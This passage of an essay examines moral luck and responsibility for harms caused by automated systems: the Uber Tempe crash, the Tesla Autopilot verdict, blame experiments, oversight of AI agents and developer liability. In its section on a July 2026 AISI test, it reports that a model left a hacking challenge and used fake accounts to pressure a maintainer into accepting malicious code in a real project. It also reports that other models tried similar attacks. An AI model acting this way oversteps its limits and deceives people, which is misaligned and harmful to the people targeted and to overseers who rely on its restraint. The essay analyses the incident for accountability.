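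Circumstantial luck is harder to assess. A delivery driver with the same habits and temperament as Vasquez, but whose van doesn't steer itself, would keep her eyes on the road and never learn how she would behave in a car that does. Research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. When she started training, the cars still carried two people, and a colleague in the next seat might have objected to the phone.

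How much this matters depends on how the job affected her. If it made sustained attention nearly impossible, she had less control, and even a firm believer in the control principle should blame her less. If it only exposed her to a temptation that the van driver never faces, she is no less at fault, and the van driver is simply lucky. The evidence suggests it did some of both. Boredom explains a wandering gaze fairly well, but it is a weaker excuse for putting on a television show, if she was watching one.

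### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human is blamed for a failure they could barely affect. The term refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a startled crew with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude lost control. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' errors.

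Tempe fits this description only partly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an autonomous vehicle threatens someone's safety. But Vasquez would have had a few seconds if she had been watching, so she could have affected the outcome. Still, she was the only person prosecutors charged. One of them told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had relied on operators doing that job instead of on emergency braking, but had done little to check that they were doing it. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, describes it as surprising that the NTSB accepted that people monitor automation badly and then named the monitor as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, since Vasquez could deserve some blame and still receive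 too much.

Recent experiments suggest that observers shift responsibility towards the human when the other team member is an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 native English speakers recruited online. Participants read about an employee who processed bank loans in a team of two, with either an AI system or another person. The team had made a harmful mistake, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility on a slider, where 100 assigned all of it to the employee.

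| Study and mistake | Participants | Person judged | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified client finances | 602 across both versions | An employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | As above | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
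| 4: discriminatory lending | 601 across both versions | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | As above | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's score was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner. (Nyilasy and colleagues give two different figures for one of the averages.) Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, and in the second study this statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind participants saw in the AI did not explain the effect.

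Nyilasy and colleagues' view that responsibility should have been split evenly is doubtful. If a machine cannot deserve blame, any blame belongs to people, and a high score for the human may reflect this rather than a bias. It is more worrying that people accepted extra responsibility themselves when they had no reason to think they had done anything wrong, although in the first study they still put their own share slightly below half.

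In the second study, participants did not assign the human a larger share of responsibility when the mistake was more serious. Outcomes may still affect blame, because participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the human and the AI, and a slider cannot record an increase for both. Participants also couldn't blame the bank or the company that built the AI, so the experiments can't show whether an operator takes blame that belongs to an employer, as Elish fears. All four studies used invented bank cases, and the researchers did not preregister them.

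### Dividing the fault

In August 2025 a Florida jury found the driver George McGee 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo in April 2019 with Autopilot on, a system that assists drivers but needs their constant supervision. He reached for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection and hit a young couple beside their parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and gravely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jurors held that Tesla's technology had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and had then failed to warn him, as The Indiana Lawyer reported in *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash, hit with $243M*.

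The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share of that was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said a pre-trial agreement limited its payment to $172 million, but the plaintiffs disputed this, according to Michigan Public (2025). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026).

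No jury divided the fault for Herzberg's death in this way. Uber settled, and prosecutors considered the company and the driver separately. The two drivers also faced very different criminal consequences. McGee, who was speeding and overriding Autopilot with the accelerator, was cited for careless driving, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Singleton Schreiber, while Vasquez was charged with homicide.

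The jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because they determine who pays how much, but shares of blame don't. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where many teams contribute to one system. In Tempe, different people wrote the braking rules, removed the second crew member, neglected the videos and approved testing with few conditions. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions at Uber, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

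Zimmerman replies that a person can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it. If two men together push an occupied car off a cliff, neither is only half responsible for the death. By the same reasoning, Vasquez and the managers were all careless, and none of them is less to blame because the others were too. This is a good answer to anyone who tries to avoid blame by pointing to other people's involvement. It does not help when each person made a small, reasonable choice and only the combination was dangerous, because sharing responsibility for an outcome does not by itself put anyone at fault. The NTSB found many faults at Uber, so the harder problem in Tempe was tracing them to particular people.

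### Supervision and meaningful control

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes that we treat a self-driving car as acting in collaboration with people. The car has a kind of agency, since it pursues goals and follows rules, but humans set those goals, supervise it and can stop it. To decide who is responsible, we should ask whose project it is and who has authority over the machine.

Under Nyholm's approach, Uber may also be responsible for the crash. Vasquez supervised the car for one evening, while the company chose the route, wrote the software and could halt the programme, which it did the day after the crash. But the authority to stop a machine matters little without a realistic chance to use it. A passenger with an emergency button has that authority too, yet few people would blame her for failing to press it in the last second. Nyholm's account is more helpful for identifying who should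 have been supervising than for judging how well they did it.

Meaningful human control is a more detailed proposal, originally from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) applies it to cars. The proposal has two conditions. Under *tracking*, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and her own moral responsibility for it. She must also have the skills and psychological capacity for the task.

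Uber's car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to slow down wherever she crosses, but the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It also suppressed braking in possible emergencies to avoid reacting to false alarms. Whether the car met the tracing condition is less clear. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, so on paper she understood the car and her role. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised this risk. The head of operations, who was also the safety manager, had no experience in safety management.

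Failing this condition should not excuse Uber, because a company could then escape blame by making sure that nobody understood its product. Putting a car on public roads without such a person is better seen as a fault in itself, like that of the clinic managers who skipped their tests.

Neither proposal removes luck, though good control can reduce its influence. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second crew member and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. With that system, a 26.5-second glance would have set off an alarm long before it ended. Careless drivers would have less time in which they could hit someone while looking away, and fewer drivers would be tempted to be careless. A pedestrian could still step out during the first second of a glance. A car that met both conditions could also kill someone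 while its crew was fully attentive, and then there might be no one to blame. Tracing ensures that someone is in a position to be at fault, not that someone is at fault. It may also produce another moral crumple zone if the designated person lacks the practical means to intervene.

### Oversight before the system acts

AI agents, which carry out long series of tasks on their own, make constant supervision even less practical. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose the benefit of delegating. Checking only overall patterns is too crude. Each meeting the agent declines may be easy to justify, even if most of the people it turns away over a week are students who need supervision.

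Baum and colleagues therefore want much of the oversight to happen before the agent acts. The leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter (such as confidentiality and her duty to her students) and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. They call it a specification failure if she leaves out something important, and an inspection failure if she doesn't read the records. Uber's neglect of jaywalkers looks like a large-scale specification failure, and its neglect of its cabin videos looks like a large-scale inspection failure, although Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human supervisor.

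Suppose the leader does all this well and the agent still leaks a colleague's unpublished manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for the leak, because she had the opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. She does not deserve blame if she can justify her instructions or has a good excuse. Her duty to answer for the leak is no smaller if the agent's maker must answer for it too. This view meets the demand for an explanation that made Sparrow's argument hard to dismiss, without blaming anyone who does not deserve it.

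Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme redistributes moral luck without abolishing it. The leader's luck now lies in whether her instructions happened to cover the situations that came up. They say she is answerable either way. But suppose two leaders write identical instructions with an omission, and only one leader's agent leaks a manuscript. Both could be asked to defend what they wrote, but only that leader has a colleague whose manuscript was leaked and who is entitled to ask her about it.

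## What developers owe when harm depends on luck

The developer of a general-purpose AI model can take the same kind of chance as the two research-group leaders, but with far more at stake than a manuscript. Suppose Ines and Omar each run a company worth $2 billion, and each releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Ines's model, while doing a job for a customer, disables software that hospitals and shops depend on. Omar's model never causes harm, though the two releases were otherwise identical.

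Whether Ines and Omar were at fault depends on what they could have done. Each release had an expected harm (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) of $10 million. In the careless version, both knew that another $4 million of testing and repairs would halve the risk, and both skipped it to save money. The work would have removed $5 million of expected harm, so it was worth doing. In the careful version, they had already taken every reasonable precaution, and their models were useful enough to justify the remaining risk.

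### Blame

In the careful version, nobody deserves blame, whichever of the three responses to moral luck is right. Ines may well feel agent-regret, but like the faultless lorry driver, she has nothing to reproach herself for. The three responses lead to different conclusions about blame only in the careless version.

Zimmerman, who denies moral luck, would say that Ines is responsible for more than Omar is, namely a disaster, but that she is no more blameworthy. It isn't obvious whether this should make us harsher on Omar or gentler on Ines. Each of them saved $4 million by leaving other people exposed to a small chance of a very large loss. If they deserve severe blame for that, so do many executives whom nobody will ever investigate.

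Someone who accepts resultant moral luck would blame Ines more, but needs to say how much more. If blame rises in proportion to the harm, as in the formula *C = F × (1 + kS)*, a modest lapse followed by a $10 billion disaster could deserve more blame than a murder. One way to avoid this result is to let the size of the fault limit how much blame the harm can add. The difference in blame between Ines and Omar may then be fairly small.

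On the epistemic reading, the disaster matters only as evidence of how careful Ines was. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer did the extra testing, leaving a risk of 1 in 2,000, or skipped it, leaving a risk of 1 in 1,000. A disaster should raise the observer's probability that the developer skipped the testing from one-half to two-thirds. A good result should barely change it, because a good result was almost certain either way, so Omar's clean record is almost no evidence that he was careful. Once investigators establish that both developers skipped the testing, the disaster provides no further evidence about Ines.

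Unlike these positions, *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea* (Özbe, 2026) argues that the effect of luck in results on blame should depend on the person's state of mind. If two drivers text at the wheel and one hits a pedestrian, that driver deserves more blame. Both took the moral risk of ending up more blameworthy, and the other driver neither intended harm nor caused any. An assassin who misses is not less blameworthy for missing, because she wanted to hit her target and so was not lucky in the everyday sense. Özbe thinks that good luck reduces blame most for negligence, less for recklessness, and not at all for directly intended harm.

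On this view, Omar deserves less blame than Ines if both carelessly underestimated the danger. The difference shrinks if they fully understood the danger and released their models anyway to beat a competitor. A saboteur who released a model to wreck hospital software, and failed, would be as blameworthy as one who succeeded. This matches many people's reactions better than a uniform rule does. But a defender of the control principle will reply that Omar had no more control over the outcome than the assassin did, and that his relief at escaping a disaster is no reason to blame him less for risking one.

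### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The epistemic condition requires only that Ines foresaw, or should have foreseen, harm of the relevant kind. She probably could not have foreseen this failure, in these hospitals, on this day, just as the motorist with bad brakes could not have foreseen that he would hit that particular child.

Deciding how broadly to describe the kind of harm a developer should foresee is difficult. The description can't be as broad as "the model might do something harmful", which is true of every model and would put every developer at fault, or as narrow as the actual accident, which would excuse everyone. A reasonable test is whether the description suggests a precaution. A developer who knows that her model can break into computer systems, and that customers will leave it working unsupervised, has reason to limit what it can access, even if she doesn't know which system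 it might damage.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) make a similar distinction in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, suggesting that people may think a developer foresaw the general possibility of an attack but not the particular hack. In their fourth study, 159 people from the United Kingdom and the United States read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In the version 81 of them read, a malicious user had ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system despite tests showing that it could suggest such attacks. In the version the other 78 read, the user had asked the system only to "generate money quickly" and gone shopping, and the developer had not tested the system properly. All participants rated the developer, the user and the system separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

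| Average blame | User ordered the hacking, developer ignored its tests | User asked only for money, developer tested too little |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |

The small difference between the two ratings of the developer was not statistically significant. Yet people thought the developer had been better able to foresee the harm when it had seen the test results (80.8 against 61.7). Apparently they did not treat ignorance as much of an excuse when the developer could have avoided it by testing. The user's behaviour also differed between the two stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's behaviour. In both stories the developer was at fault and the harm occurred, so the study cannot show how people would judge Ines in the careful version, or Omar in either version.

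### The July 2026 test incident

A real case with no reported harm shows how hard it can be to separate choice from luck. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went outside the challenge and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve the code. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and describes the behaviour as more severe than AISI staff had anticipated.

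Several of the conditions were AISI's choices. Its staff had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. They had no monitoring designed to track the test as it ran, and they had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route.

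AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour, so good preparation deserves some of the credit. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and before staff stopped the tests, the outcome had depended on people whom AISI did not control. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. These people were skilful, but AISI was lucky that the model ran into people this cautious. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

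AISI's decisions before the test would have been the same even if a tired maintainer had approved the code. Anyone who denies moral luck should therefore judge those decisions as they would if the attack had succeeded. The verdict need not be harsh, because open internet access was common practice in such tests and AISI had a serious reason to allow it, which was to learn what the models could do. AISI is easier to criticise for failing to reconsider an old judgement.

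The incident also gave other developers and testers warning that a capable agent may cause this kind of harm when given a hard task and open internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that other models attempted similar attacks in simulated versions of the situation. If Ines had released her model after these findings without precautions against such attacks, she could hardly call herself careful.

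### Answerability

AISI published its first account a week after discovering the incident, and Anthropic, the developer, published its own in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations explained themselves although no harm had come to light. People can reasonably ask Omar to explain why he skipped his testing too, but in practice they won't, because nothing will prompt them to find out that he did. If developers had a duty to report near misses, whether they had to explain themselves would depend less on luck.

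It is harder to say what a careful Ines owes the hospitals, since she has no fault to explain. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that she is still answerable. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without fault, if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and all drivers have a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener calls this strict answerability. It differs from strict liability in law because the driver can still escape blame by showing that he took proper care.

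Kiener's argument begins with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and although he did all he could, a child died. Kiener thinks the next best thing the driver can do is face the parents, tell them what happened, and assure them that he took care. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them.

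Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver should do, but says the argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement he made. One could also agree that the driver should talk to the parents but explain this by ordinary decency. Kiener's account better explains why the parents are entitled to an answer from the driver in particular, since a passing stranger could be just as kind.

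On this account, Ines is answerable for the disaster in the careful version and Omar is not, because he caused no disaster. Luck therefore affects answerability even when it cannot affect blame. Others will also have to answer, since engineers, testers and users may have contributed to the harm and had duties to guard against it. Kiener accepts this and says that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The hospitals could then face the problem of many hands, in which a dozen people each give a partial answer.

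Kiener has also proposed that people can make themselves answerable by saying they are, much as a patient gives permission by consenting. This improves on Champagne and Tonkens's idea that a commander could accept blame in advance for whatever a weapon does. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so accepting blame cannot make a faultless commander blameworthy, and a careless one is blameworthy whether or not she accepts it. Answerability does not require fault, so Ines could take it on before the release or after the disaster.

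Ines could decline to make a voluntary declaration, and developers with the most to explain have the most reason to keep quiet. Declarations are also easy to make, and executives often say that they take full responsibility and then carry on as before. Strict answerability solves the problem of refusal in principle, because Ines has the duty to answer whether she accepts it or not, but answering could still be too easy. Kiener allows that a sentence or two may be enough when everyone knows that the person was not at fault. Nobody outside Ines's company knows that, so her answer would have to include the records of what she tested and why she released the model.

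Goetze (2022) goes further in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that computing professionals must take responsibility for what their systems do, even when they are not to blame. The duty comes from what Goetze calls moral entanglement, a special connection between the professionals' own agency and the behaviour of the systems they develop. Parents have a similar connection to their children. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, most parents would apologise and offer to pay without thinking they had done wrong. Goetze also worries that professionals exploit the confusion over responsibility by accepting praise for their inventions while deflecting demands to repair the damage.

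Goetze complains that rival solutions, such as new liability laws and enforceable professional codes, "smack of arbitrariness" because an authority imposes them to work around the problem. Moral entanglement is meant to avoid this by building on norms people already follow. But the same complaint applies to how it determines who is entangled. Hundreds of people may have worked on Ines's model, including someone who designed its menus, and some had far more influence over the risk than others. It would be less arbitrary to make the duty heavier for those who had more say over whether and how to release the model. Ines would then owe the fullest answer, and the menu designer might owe none.

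### Payment

An explanation would not compensate the hospitals for their losses. Under American negligence law, a victim generally has to show that the defendant had a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the loss in a way the law recognises. Ines would therefore owe the victims compensation in the careless version but nothing in the careful one, where they would bear the whole $10 billion loss. Omar would owe nothing in either version, because nobody has a loss to claim for.

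Negligence cases also require someone to divide the fault, and a recent experiment suggests that AI complicates this. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. They first divided fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

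Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks for this question, 69 (36 per cent) had assigned the system some fault in at least one case. When they had to reassign that fault, they often did not give all of it to the company that deployed the system. One participant had assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. After the system was removed as an option, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell by 10 percentage points.

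Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage, and its frequency depends on who should take on the system's share of fault. Blame leaked to the victim or user in 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system if the company should absorb all of that fault, but in only 27 per cent if everyone's share should grow in proportion. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm. Leakage to victims costs them money, since courts usually reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault. Leakage to users also hurts victims when a user who cannot pay takes on fault that would otherwise have gone to a company that can. For this second problem, Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover everything they are owed from any one of the careless parties.

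Strict liability avoids much of this by making a company pay for the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. Ines would owe compensation in both versions. She could still be blameless, because she would owe it on the grounds that she chose to run the risk and can spread its cost among her customers or insure against it. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about, whereas negligence only requires her to meet the standard a court would apply.

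The European Union is about to apply a form of strict liability to AI. The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Directive 2024/2853 now treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A patient injured when Ines's model disabled a hospital's software might therefore have a claim, but a shop that only lost sales would not.

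The patient would still have to show that the model was defective. The directive also gives companies a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. It is most likely to succeed in a case like the careful version, so some victims of faultless harm could still go uncompensated.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Members of the European Parliament are now divided over bringing such rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) connects the renewed debate to recent incidents involving AI agents, including some during testing. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make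 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer.

Even perfect strict liability would not give Ines and Omar enough reason to be careful, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Each release has an expected harm of $10 million, but a company worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, its expected payment is only $2 million. The extra testing would cost $4 million and halve the risk. That would save the public $5 million on average but the company only $1 million, so a developer who cared only about money would skip the testing.

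The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes to make up the difference through smaller accidents that companies can afford to pay for. If an accident shows that a developer risked something much worse, Weil would have the court add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk. Suppose each release also has a 1-in-100 chance of a related accident that causes $50 million of harm. Bankruptcy leaves $8 million of expected harm uncovered per release. To recover that through a 1-in-100 accident, the court would have to add $800 million in punitive damages to the $50 million in compensation. The company could pay that, and its expected payments would now equal the expected harm. If the extra testing halved both risks, it would reduce the company's expected payments by about $5.25 million and be worth its cost.

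The proposal works only if the small accidents and the large one have the same causes. Otherwise a company could cheaply prevent the small ones without reducing the risk of a disaster. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The award in this example is sixteen times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional.

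Luck would still influence who pays under Weil's scheme, since a developer who had no small accident would pay nothing. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost more evenly. If an insurer covered the full $10 billion, Ines and Omar would each pay a premium of at least $10 million, whatever happened afterwards. But the insurer would need enough money to cover the disaster and would have to estimate a 1-in-1,000 risk for a new kind of product with almost no record of disasters.
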